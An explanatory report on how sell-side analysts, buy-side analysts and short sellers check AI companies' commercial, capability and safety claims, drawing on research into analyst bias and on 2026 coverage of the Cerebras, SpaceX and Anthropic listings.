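# Financial analysts and short sellers as independent evaluators of AI claims

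## What do analysts and short sellers do, and what do AI companies claim?

Financial analysts study companies to judge what their shares are worth. Short sellers bet that a share price will fall, and some of them publish investigations of the companies they bet against. Both have reason to check what a company tells investors, although neither group exists to check technology. In recent years, much of what companies tell investors has been about artificial intelligence (AI), including how many customers pay for it, what it can do, and how safely it behaves. Outsiders mostly cannot inspect the systems to verify these claims, and formal auditing of AI is still new. It remains an open question whether people with money at stake do some of this checking, and how well.

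### Analysts, ratings and price targets

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes forecasts of a company's earnings along with a rating, usually buy, hold or sell. The firm's clients read the research and pay for it through fees or trading commissions. The firm may also earn money from the companies its analysts cover, for example by managing a sale of new shares, and researchers have long studied how much this biases the ratings. A buy-side analyst works for an investor, such as a pension fund or hedge fund. The fund pays the analyst from the fees it charges for managing people's money, and it usually keeps the research private because a good idea loses value once everybody trades on it.

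Most ratings come with a price target, the price the analyst expects the share to reach, typically within twelve months. One common method is to forecast earnings per share and multiply by what investors will probably pay for each dollar of earnings. An analyst who expects earnings of $4 a share and a multiple of 30 arrives at a target of $120. If the share trades at $100, that implies a gain of 20% and most likely a buy rating. A company's statements about its AI affect the target only by changing the analyst's earnings forecast or multiple. An analyst who believes a new model will win customers raises the earnings forecast, and one who thinks the model is overrated lowers it, but the method doesn't require either of them to test the model.

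Some firms, such as Morningstar, sell research but don't sell shares for the companies they cover. In June 2026 Morningstar valued the rocket company SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of what SpaceX was asking in its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Buyers paid the higher price anyway. SpaceX ended its first day of trading at $2.1 trillion, and in late November its market value was still near $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Morningstar may still be right, since a valuation is based on many years ahead, but one sceptical analyst evidently had little effect on the price. Tech Times reported that funds that track an index had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days, whatever their managers thought of it.

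### How a short sale works

Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. For example, a trader might think that a company trading at $100 a share has exaggerated its AI. The trader borrows 1,000 shares through a broker, which gets them from its own inventory, other clients' accounts or an outside lender. The trader immediately sells them for $100,000, but still owes 1,000 shares and pays a borrowing fee of, say, 20% a year until the shares are returned.

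Three months later the price has dropped to $80. The trader buys 1,000 shares for $80,000 and returns them. A quarter of the yearly fee on the original $100,000 comes to $5,000, which leaves a profit of $15,000. If the price has instead climbed to $150, the trader has to buy the shares for $150,000 and loses $55,000, including the fee.

| | Price falls to $80 | Price rises to $150 |
|---|---|---|
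| Sale of 1,000 borrowed shares | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Purchase of 1,000 shares to return | −$80,000 | −$150,000 |
| Borrowing fee, three months at 20% a year | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Result | +$15,000 | −$55,000 |

These sums leave out commissions, interest on any cash the trader borrows, and dividends, which a short seller must pay to the lender. They also assume a constant fee. According to the broker Ally, the fee varies daily and depends on the value of the position, so the trader in the losing case would probably have paid somewhat more than $5,000. Wealthsimple, another broker, describes the rate as negligible for some large, stable companies, but says it can reach 50% a year or more for shares that are hard to borrow. At 50%, the successful trade above would earn $7,500.

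A long wait can reduce a short seller's profit as much as a high fee rate. At 20% a year, a trader who correctly predicts the fall to $80 but waits a year for it pays $20,000 in fees and earns nothing. A short seller therefore needs to be right about both the company and when other investors will notice.

The trader in the example can gain at most $95,000, if the shares become worthless after three months. But the possible loss has no limit because a share price can in theory keep rising forever, as staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, warn in their *Investor Bulletin* on short sales. In early 2021, small investors drove up the share price of the retailer GameStop by more than 1,600% in about fifteen days, according to Ally. In a short squeeze, a rise like this pushes short sellers to buy shares back to limit their losses, and their buying lifts the price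 further.

Most short sellers keep their reasons private, partly because publicity could attract rivals and drive up the borrowing fee. The public sees the short interest, which is the share of a company's stock that short sellers have borrowed, sold and not yet returned. It is a poor guide to what anyone thinks of the company's claims. SEC staff point out that some traders sell short to hedge other holdings or to meet a rush of demand from buyers. Even a trader who expects the price to fall may simply think the shares are too expensive.

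An activist short seller bets against a company and then publishes a short report, which sets out specific allegations against the company, in the hope that other investors will sell. Hindenburg Research did this to the truck maker Nikola in September 2020. Among other things, it alleged that Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill so that it seemed to drive under its own power. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud two years later, though President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Publishing such a report is legal in the United States unless the seller manipulates the price, for instance by making statements the seller knows to be false. For an outsider who wants to know whether a company's technology works, activists are much more useful than the other group because they give reasons that other people can check, though those reasons may not hold up.

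### What AI companies claim

The claims that matter here fall roughly into three kinds: commercial, capability and safety.

Commercial claims concern customers and revenue. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a funding round in September 2025, it said that it served more than 300,000 business customers and that its "run-rate revenue" had passed $5 billion in August, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. Run-rate revenue is an extrapolation, usually the latest month multiplied by twelve, so the $5 billion meant about $420 million in one month. It could easily be mistaken for a full year's revenue. Accountants can settle such claims using contracts, invoices and bank records, which they routinely examine.

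A capability claim is a statement about what an AI product or its hardware can do. Some claims are specific enough to test easily. Cerebras, a designer of AI chips, said in 2024 that its new service for running AI models was 20 times faster than cloud services built on Nvidia's chips, which a customer could check by timing them. Other claims are vaguer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, credited its model GPT-4 with "human-level performance" on graduate exams, and Anthropic has advertised Claude's "graduate-level reasoning". In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use both statements as examples of a common gap between what a company tested and what it says the test proves. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which cannot (such as intelligence). They then ask what the company claims, what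 it tested, and whether the two match.

Their main case is GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences, since the test covers only three sciences and has no open-ended questions. The score is largely insufficient to show that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. The model might have that ability, but the company would need other evidence to show it. This matters to investors because the broad claim is the best selling point, and an analyst who checks only that the company reported its score correctly will find nothing wrong.

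Safety claims are statements about how a company tests, limits or controls the risks of an AI system. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. The company said it had made the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need in order to copy the model) harder to steal and had added safeguards to limit the model's use in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outsiders can test the safeguards by typing requests into the product and trying to get past them, but they can't easily check how well the weights are protected, because almost all of the evidence is inside the company. A year without a known theft could equally be the result of good security, good luck or a theft that nobody noticed.

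AI washing spans the first two kinds. The term means overstating how much AI a company has or what that AI does, and it applies to firms that hardly use AI as well as firms that build it. In one of the first American enforcement cases, in March 2024, the investment adviser Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty after the SEC found that it had advertised using its clients' data in machine learning when it had never done so.

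### Which AI companies investors can bet against

Until 2026, investors could not buy or short shares in any of the best-known specialist AI developers. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Cerebras had listed earlier that year. Much other AI work happens at companies that have long been listed, such as Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, though a bet against Alphabet is also a bet against its vast advertising business.

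Elon Musk's AI company xAI is a similar case. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed in June, so investors can now bet against xAI only by betting against all of SpaceX. Newsday reported that the merged company was valued at $1.25 trillion, compared with $800 billion for SpaceX alone the year before. On those numbers, most of that bet is against the rocket and satellite business.

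By mid-July, short sellers had sold about 185 million borrowed SpaceX shares, or about 29% of those available for trading, according to data from the research firm S3 Partners cited in The News International's *SpaceX stock under pressure as short sellers increase bets* (2026). A month later, *Are SpaceX Shares at the Beginning of a Trillion-Dollar Short Squeeze?* (Terzo, 2026) put the short interest at 11%, down from 34%, after the shares had risen by nearly 35% in a few weeks. These figures don't show how many of the traders had any view of xAI's models.

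Anthropic offers short sellers a more direct target, but its listing does not make every share available to borrow. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the fund manager Michael Kramer calculated from the prospectus that the IPO covered only about 8.4% of the company. Lock-up agreements, which bar existing holders from selling for a set time, cover most of the rest. A small supply of tradable shares tends to make borrowing difficult and expensive. The supply will grow quickly, from the 1.127 billion shares in the offering to about 2.75 billion by early February 2027. Short sellers began increasing their positions in the weeks after the debut, Investing.com reported in *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*.

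OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft prospectus that the public can't see until shortly before the company starts marketing the shares. By December 1, OpenAI had delayed the expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

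Private companies largely escape the scrutiny that listed companies face. Outsiders generally cannot borrow their shares, so someone who spent six months proving an OpenAI claim false could not pay for the work by shorting the company. Banks have little reason to publish ratings on shares that most of their clients cannot trade. US law requires listed companies to publish audited annual accounts, quarterly results and a description of their main risks, while private companies can generally withhold all three.

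Investors in private companies ask questions, often with confidential access to the accounts, and they can refuse the price. According to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion in September, but investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI later cut its target to $1.25 trillion, and the sum it sought from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Their scrutiny affected the deal, but the public learned only the price. Investors who decline such a deal seldom explain why in public, and those who invest own shares that would lose value if they voiced their doubts.

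### Four tests for an evaluator

The weight an outsider's verdict on an AI claim deserves depends on the outsider's access to the evidence, competence to interpret it, incentive to report it truthfully, and penalty for being wrong. These factors apply equally to auditors, government institutes, and hedge funds.

Access to evidence depends on both the claim and the evaluator. Anyone can read a listed company's accounts or subscribe to its chatbot, and a determined short seller can interview former employees. Almost nobody outside the company can examine unreleased models or security logs unless the company agrees to show them. Evaluators who have access may still lack the expertise to judge what they see. An analyst who would immediately notice revenue booked too early may have no idea whether a GPQA score supports a claim about reasoning, while a machine-learning researcher may well understand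 the score but miss the accounting problem.

Each of these evaluators has a financial incentive. A bank may want business from the company its analyst rates, a short seller gains when the price falls, and an AI auditor is often paid by the company it audits. These incentives affect which questions evaluators ask and which answers they publish, but they don't make a finding false.

The penalty for being wrong is a less reliable check on investors than it looks, because it depends on the share price, which can move for reasons unrelated to the claim. A mistaken short seller can lose $55,000 on a $100,000 position, while a mistaken commentator loses nothing. But a short seller who exposes a false statement also loses money if other investors keep buying. On December 15, 2026, holders of up to 303 million more Anthropic shares become free to sell them, and if enough of them do, a short seller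 with a mistaken theory about Claude could still profit.

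## How biased are financial analysts?

Sell-side analysts seldom advise selling. *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies* (Butters, 2026) lists 12,840 ratings in June 2026 on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Of these, 59.4% were buys, 35.7% holds and 4.9% sells. The information technology sector had the highest share of buys, at 69%. The average share of buys has risen slowly, from 52.0% over the five years to September 2021, according to FactSet's 2021 edition of the same count, to 55.8% over the five years to June 2026.

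These numbers suggest bias but don't prove it. Analysts may prefer to cover companies they like, and a broker can quietly drop a company instead of publishing a sell rating. Share prices also rise in most years, so an analyst who uses "buy" to mean "this will go up" could give most companies that rating and be right. Price targets are harder to explain without bias. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) reports that in March 2026 they implied a 28.9% rise in the S&P 500 over twelve months, which would be an exceptionally good year. A proper test for bias has to compare analysts who have a reason to flatter a company with analysts who don't.

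### Why an analyst might be too positive

The best-known reason for analysts' bias is investment banking. Companies that pay a bank to manage a share sale or merger care what its analyst thinks of them. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys from the 1990s in which about 75% of executives whose companies had gone public called the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation key factors in choosing a bank. Analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of colleagues who didn't. An internal Morgan Stanley memo that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992 set out the policy: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". AI companies now pay many of the same banks to sell their shares and debt.

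Trading commissions also encourage analysts to be optimistic, even at brokers with no banking business. Any client with cash can act on a buy rating, but only clients who own the shares or are willing to sell short can act on a sell rating. Hong and Kubik (2003) note in *Analyzing the Analysts* that few investors will short. A persuasive buy rating therefore tends to bring in more orders than an equally persuasive sell rating.

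Analysts also need to talk to company managers, and they struggle to forecast next quarter's earnings if the finance director avoids them. Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that analysts bias their forecasts to please managers and get better access to what managers know. In the pattern they studied, an analyst starts the year with an optimistic forecast, which helps the share price, and then cuts it to slightly below what the company will probably earn, so that the company can beat it. Analysts who did this went on to forecast more accurately and were less likely to lose their jobs, whether or not their employer had an investment bank.

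Recent forecasts for large companies fit the second step. *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026) reports that over the past twenty years, analysts have cut their earnings forecasts for the S&P 500 by an average of 4.2% during each quarter, and that 87% of the companies then beat the forecasts for the second quarter of 2026. Analysts may lower their forecasts to flatter companies, but companies can also steer forecasts down through the guidance they give about their own earnings. Either way, the same analyst can be too optimistic about a company's next five years while underestimating the earnings it is about to report.

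Herding works differently because it pulls forecasts towards the average, whatever the average is. Analysts have an excuse for being wrong if everyone else was wrong too. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that brokers were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate forecasts, and also for forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. A junior analyst who thinks everyone has overrated a company's AI therefore has a good reason to say so quietly, or to wait until someone senior says it first.

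### When banks rate their own clients

Michaely and Womack tested the banking motive on 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They collected the recommendations that analysts sent to First Call, a service that distributed brokers' research, during each company's first year on the market. Of the 214 buy recommendations, 112 came from analysts at the lead underwriter, the bank that organised the company's IPO, and 102 from analysts at other firms.

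The underwriter's staff had examined the company closely before selling its shares, so they might have known more about it than outsiders did. If so, the companies they recommended should have done better afterwards than those outsiders recommended. Michaely and Womack measured this with abnormal returns, the difference between a share's price change and that of similar-sized companies. A share that rose by 10% while similar-sized companies rose by 15% had an abnormal return of −5%.

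| Average abnormal return | Underwriter's buys | Other analysts' buys |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year after | −5.3% | +13.1% |
| One year after (median) | −11.6% | +3.5% |

Shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did 18.4 percentage points worse over the year than those recommended by other analysts. The gap was still 15.5 points after the researchers allowed for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation. Underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client would most want help, while other analysts recommended shares that had been rising.

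To check whether some banks just had poor analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's buy recommendations for companies it had taken public with its recommendations for companies other banks had taken public. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the recommendations did better when another bank had handled the IPO, so the same firms were apparently capable of good judgement about companies that weren't their clients.

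Biased analysts aren't necessarily dishonest. A company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the bank's analyst could sincerely have been too optimistic from the start. An analyst who helped sell shares at $18 may also find it hard to believe they are worth only $14. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals about the cause of the bias, and 23 blamed the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. Such a small poll can't establish other people's motives, although the bankers had little to gain by accusing their own profession. A client who buys on an overly optimistic recommendation loses the same amount whether or not the analyst was sincere. Sincerity matters more to regulators, because separating analysts from bankers doesn't prevent sincere mistakes.

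Results also varied widely around these averages. Only 51% of the shares that the other analysts recommended beat their benchmark over the following year, compared with 41% of the underwriters' choices. The other analysts owed their high average to a few shares that did very well. Of the companies in the sample, 78% were worth less than $200 million, and the IPOs took place before the current rules on research existed. The study is good evidence that banking ties distort ratings, but a poor guide to how large the distortion would be today at a company worth a trillion dollars.

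### What optimism does for a career

Hong and Kubik asked whether brokers reward optimism. They followed the forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they used analysts' moves between brokerages instead. Each year they classed ten firms as high-status, based on which had the most winners in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll, in which money managers vote for the best analysts. These firms paid much more than others.

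They then ranked the analysts covering each company by the size of their forecast errors and turned each rank into a score from 100 (best) to 0 (worst):

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1)

The third most accurate of eight analysts, for example, scores 71. The score compares analysts who cover the same company, so covering a company whose earnings are hard to predict doesn't lower it. Hong and Kubik measured optimism separately, by how often an analyst's forecasts were above the consensus.

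Accuracy helped analysts' careers. The most accurate tenth were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a high-status firm, and the least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely to move down from one. But optimism also helped, even among equally accurate analysts. The most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. These effects are smaller in absolute terms than they sound, because only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at lower-status firms moved up in a given year. A 90% increase raises that chance to roughly 5%.

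The results also varied with the brokers' own interests. When analysts covered companies that their employer had taken public, inaccuracy hurt their careers less and optimism helped them more, though the statistical evidence for both differences is fairly weak. Accuracy also seemed to matter less during the dot-com boom, between 1996 and 2000. Hong and Kubik mention the famous case of Jonathan Cohen, who used valuation models and couldn't accept the projections of internet companies' managers. He left Merrill Lynch, and the firm hired the much more enthusiastic Henry Blodget. Optimistic analysts may also have something else that brokers like, such as a talent for selling, and data on job moves can't separate its effect from that of optimism.

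This evidence concerns forecasts, so it only indirectly shows what happens to an analyst who downgrades a company. Ke and Yu's findings suggest that analysts who upset managers can lose access to information and eventually their jobs. Yet analysts do sometimes downgrade their employers' clients. In Michaely and Womack's sample, underwriters' analysts removed 20 companies from their buy lists, and other analysts removed 22. Only three of the sample's 360 recommendations were sell ratings, and none of those came from an underwriter.

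### The rules since 2003

After the dot-com crash, US regulators accused a group of large banks of publishing biased research to win banking business. The Global Research Analyst Settlement of 2003 resolved the cases. It eventually covered two individuals, including Blodget, and twelve banks, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The banks paid fines and had to separate their analysts from their bankers, with a chaperone present whenever the two groups communicated. They also had to pay for independent research and publish standard disclosures, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025).

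Two broader sets of rules cover the rest of the industry. The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC) requires analysts to certify that their research is truthful and that nobody has paid them for a specific recommendation. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, adopted Rule 2241 in 2015. Under that rule, bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Firms may not pay analysts for contributions to banking business, and analysts may not solicit such business. Research reports must prominently disclose conflicts of interest. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's president, Robert Cook, describes these terms and says the rule covers more than 250 firms beyond those in the settlement.

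The settlement's last restrictions no longer apply. The SEC agreed on December 5, 2025 to end them, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. The banks had argued that industry-wide rules made the restrictions unnecessary, and the settlement had always contained a clause allowing newer rules to replace it. Regulation AC and Rule 2241 remain in force. The most important restriction to go was probably the chaperone requirement. Banks must still keep barriers between analysts and bankers, but they now have more freedom in designing them.

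Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, warned in December 2025 that the decision could make analysts corrupt again. Cook replied with an example Levitt himself had used. In 2014, analysts at several firms improperly pitched for a role in the same IPO, and FINRA punished both those whose banks were under the settlement and those whose banks weren't, using its own rules. The case gives some support to Cook's conclusion that the settlement was redundant, but it also shows that neither set of rules stopped the analysts from pitching. Cook was also defending rules that FINRA had written. FINRA is now considering changes to those rules too. Its October 2026 agenda lists a plan to "streamline" them, although FINRA was still gathering opinions then and had not filed a proposal.

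The ratings show little sign of a lasting effect from the settlement. Buy ratings became less common in the early 2000s, but a market crash and several other new rules came at about the same time. The share of buys has since climbed back, and nearly all of the recent climb happened while the settlement was still in force. In Butters's count, buys had already reached 57.5% in December 2025, a few weeks after the SEC's decision, so the end of the settlement can't explain much of the current figure.

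One likely reason is that the rules address only one of the motives. They keep bankers out of decisions about an analyst's pay, but clients still trade on buy ratings, company managers still choose which analysts to talk to, and analysts still want better jobs. Horton, Serafeim and Wu, in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later hire them. Their forecasts for potential employers were relatively optimistic early in the year and relatively pessimistic at the end, but their forecasts for other banks showed no such pattern. The more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. The pattern became stronger after the settlement.

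### How much the bias misleads investors

Even analysts with conflicts of interest have a reason to be right fairly often. Their most important readers are professional investors, who remember bad advice and vote in the *Institutional Investor* poll that helps to set analysts' pay. An analyst whom nobody believes can't bring in trades or banking clients for long. Hong and Kubik's results suggest that brokers do care about accuracy.

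Investors also know about the conflicts. In Michaely and Womack's sample, share prices rose less after a buy recommendation from an underwriter (2.7%) than after one from anyone else (4.4%), though chance could explain the difference. The shares underwriters recommended then lagged for a year, so investors had apparently not discounted the recommendations enough. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) estimated each firm's conflict from its banking and trading revenue, and found that firms with larger conflicts issued more positive ratings. Their other results were more reassuring. Share price reactions suggested that investors allowed properly for the conflicts, and the size of the conflict did not predict how shares performed in the year after an upgrade or downgrade.

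The two studies disagree partly because they cover different companies. Michaely and Womack studied only companies in their first year on the market, when investors have little history to compare with an analyst's opinion. Agrawal and Chen included companies that investors had known for years. A newly listed AI developer is much more like Michaely and Womack's companies in this respect, even if it is thousands of times larger than they were.

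In *Conflict or Credibility*, Spindler goes further and argues that the conflicts were useful. US law makes it risky for a company to share optimistic private information during a share sale, because investors can sue if the optimism proves wrong. On this view, an enthusiastic analyst at the underwriter could pass on good news that the company couldn't safely publish. If this were true of most cases, the underwriters' recommendations should have performed better than everyone else's, but in 1990 and 1991 they performed worse.

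A consistent bias does little harm to a reader who knows about it. Suppose one analyst always forecasts earnings 10 cents a share below the true figure, while another misses by 5 cents in a random direction. The second analyst's errors are smaller, but a client who has noticed the first analyst's bias can add 10 cents and get the exact figure. According to *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, analysts with consistent errors are less likely to be demoted and more likely to be named star analysts, and some deliberately forecast too low to be consistent. The benefit is larger where professional investors own more of the shares, presumably because they are the ones who correct for the bias.

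Not every forecast is too high. In December 2025, FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025) asked whether analysts were overestimating the S&P 500's 2026 earnings, which they then put at $309.22 a share. By the end of August 2026, analysts had raised their estimate by about 17%, to $361.38. The year's final earnings were not yet known, but a reader who had lowered the December forecast to correct for analysts' usual optimism would have moved further from the August estimate.

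### What a reader can still learn

A downgrade usually carries more information than a buy. Suppose half the companies an analyst covers will do well and half will do badly. The analyst gives a buy rating to 90% of the good ones and, because of the pressures above, to 50% of the bad ones. Then 70% of the ratings are buys, close to the actual share in information technology. A buy raises the chance that a company is one of the good ones from 50% to only 64%, while a hold or sell lowers it to 17%, so even a hold from this analyst is effectively a sell.

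Share prices roughly fit this reasoning. In Michaely and Womack's sample, prices rose by an average of 3.5% on a new buy recommendation and fell by 12.7% when an analyst removed a company from the buy list. The second figure comes from only 42 cases, and some of those analysts were reacting to bad news that would have hurt the shares anyway. The gap is still large, and is one reason to pay more attention to changes in ratings than to the ratings themselves.

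The size of a cut to an earnings forecast matters. Analysts have lowered their S&P 500 forecasts by an average of 2.2% a quarter over the past five years, so a 2% cut for one company may be routine. A 15% cut when forecasts for its rivals are rising deserves a closer look, especially if the analyst's employer does business with the company. It also helps to check whether anyone without such ties shares a positive view. Among the companies that Michaely and Womack followed for two years after the IPO, those with a buy recommendation from the underwriter alone had an average abnormal return of −18.1%, compared with +33.6% for those with buy recommendations from both the underwriter and another firm's analyst.

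None of these signals shows directly whether a company's technology works, because an analyst who downgrades an AI company, or a trader who shorts it, may just think the shares are too expensive. The reasons in an analyst's report are more useful than the rating for judging the technology. For example, if the analyst lowered the revenue forecast because customers are cancelling their subscriptions after a trial, a reader can ask those customers what went wrong.

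## Have analysts seen through exaggerated AI claims?

Analysts have only a short record of covering the specialist AI companies that listed in 2026, and their longest is on Cerebras. Its shares began trading on May 14 after an IPO at $185 a share. *Cerebras Systems (CBRS)* (Griffin, 2026) lists the first ratings from ten brokers, all published on June 8 and all buys or the equivalent. All ten brokers had underwritten the IPO, which raised about $6.38 billion according to Cerebras (2026). They published on the same day because banks customarily wait 25 days after an IPO, the period in which dealers must still give buyers a prospectus.

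The ten price targets ran from $250 to $340 and averaged $294. Morgan Stanley set the lowest and Citigroup the highest. Both were lead underwriters, so a bigger role in the sale didn't mean a higher target. The only other ratings in Griffin's list came from Zacks and Wall Street Zen, which both had the shares at hold by June 9. They rate shares largely by formula, which can't be used to check whether a chip works.

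By August 12 the shares stood at about $262. Mizuho cut its target from $310 to $300 the next day but kept its "outperform" rating (Edgeman, 2026, *Mizuho Lowers Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Price Target to $300.00*). Needham repeated its buy rating and $300 target a week later (Sanders, 2026, *Cerebras Systems' (CBRS) Buy Rating Reiterated at Needham & Company LLC*). The shares closed at $112.56 on October 28, the day the short seller Culper Research alleged that Cerebras's chips wear out early, according to a notice from Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman, a law firm looking for investors to represent (*Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Investigation*, 2026). That price was 39% below the IPO price and 62% below the average of the ten targets.

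The fall doesn't prove that the analysts misjudged the technology. Culper's report accounts for less than $7 of it, since the shares had already dropped to about $119 the day before. The allegations are unconfirmed, and the June targets run until mid-2027. But the analysts could have pursued a claim they heard on the June earnings call. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that problems with thermal expansion, power delivery and cooling were "solved years ago", according to another law firm's notice, Levi & Korsinsky's *CBRS SHAREHOLDER INVESTIGATION* (2026). Checking his claim would require failure rates from the data centres that use the chips.

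### Anthropic's first ratings

Anthropic's IPO paid its banks at least $550 million. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each underwrote 20.5% of the offering and earned $113 million (Chittum, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*). JPMorgan and Citigroup each underwrote 10% and earned roughly $55 million, and Bank of America underwrote 3%. The offering had 22 underwriters (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans*).

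FINRA bars underwriters' analysts from publishing for ten days after an IPO of this kind. They customarily wait 25 days, which would put their first notes at about December 14, the day before the lock-up release. Before 2015, the banks managing an IPO could not publish research within fifteen days of such a release, because an enthusiastic note can help insiders sell at a good price. FINRA dropped that restriction when it adopted Rule 2241.

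The first ratings came from Citizens, Needham, Wedbush and Canaccord Genuity, which all rated Anthropic a buy or the equivalent. They published within the ten days, so presumably none of them had helped to sell the shares. By December 1, at least twelve analysts rated it a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). About 80% of these ratings were buys, compared with 69% for the technology sector in June.

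Underwriting can't fully explain favourable ratings. Needham and Wedbush recommended Cerebras, whose shares they had underwritten, and then recommended Anthropic too. New Street Research and Melius, which have no investment banking business, were just as positive. New Street's Pierre Ferragu issued a buy rating before Anthropic listed, according to Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic's Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO*. Melius set a target of $155, 87% above the IPO price, according to 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*. These analysts may simply have liked the company, and they may turn out to be right.

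Banks left out of Anthropic's IPO can still hope for a role in OpenAI's, and AI companies are also borrowing heavily. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 through banks whose analysts rate its shares. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried to limit one conflict of interest by keeping the bankers on its IPO away from OpenAI work for six months. The restriction apparently covers only the core members of each team, so their colleagues could still pitch to OpenAI, and it does not reduce analysts' incentive to please Anthropic.

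Press accounts of the notes contain little about testing Claude. Baird's Rob Oliver cited the "rapid" adoption of Anthropic's new models and their frequent appearance at the top of AI leaderboards. High leaderboard scores are some evidence, but they have the limits that Salaudeen and colleagues described for GPQA. Needham's Scott Berg called Anthropic the "leader in frontier intelligence" and pointed to demand for its coding agents, according to *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'* (Chittum, 2026). Demand is better evidence than an advertisement because businesses that pay for a coding agent have usually tried it, but it can't show how often the agent makes mistakes that nobody notices.

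In these notes, analysts discuss safety mainly as something that affects sales. Citizens listed Anthropic's practice of building safety into model development among the company's strengths, and unexpected behaviour by the models among its main risks, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed training its next model until January and had to "build with extraordinary care". Wedbush's Ygal Arounian told clients that he didn't expect "material impacts" on revenue unless the delays lasted longer. His comment doesn't address whether the extra care makes the model safer.

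The share price also doesn't show whether these analysts understood the technology. Berg called the shares a "steal" at $81.92, and a week later they traded at around $110. MarketWatch linked part of the rise to Amodei's essay on regulation and an expected cybersecurity announcement, neither of which showed whether Berg's opinion of Claude was right.

### Analysts who doubted too much

Sceptics have also made expensive mistakes. In April 2025 Jay Goldberg, an analyst at the broker Seaport, gave Nvidia a rare sell rating and a target of $100, when the shares cost about $109. Goldberg argued that the price already reflected demand for the company's chips, that customers found its systems complicated to deploy, and that its largest customers were designing their own chips. Each point was reasonable, but the shares nearly doubled within six months.

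Jim Covello, the head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, doubted the technology itself. In June 2024 he argued that companies were about to spend around $1 trillion on AI, and that to justify the cost it would have to solve complex problems, which he said it wasn't designed to do. Customers have evidently found more uses for it than he expected. Citizens expects Anthropic to take in $52.5 billion in 2026 and $137 billion in 2027. A large part of the demand is for writing software, which most people would consider complex.

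Covello's worry about cost has held up better. Ken Mahoney, who runs an asset management firm, advised investors not to rush into Anthropic, citing a *Financial Times* column on its nearly $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments. The column estimated that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion of annual revenue to earn an adequate return on them. New Street, which recommends the shares, forecasts revenue of over $500 billion in 2030 (Seyfferth, 2026, *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*). If both estimates are roughly right, even a very successful Anthropic might not have earned an adequate return by then.

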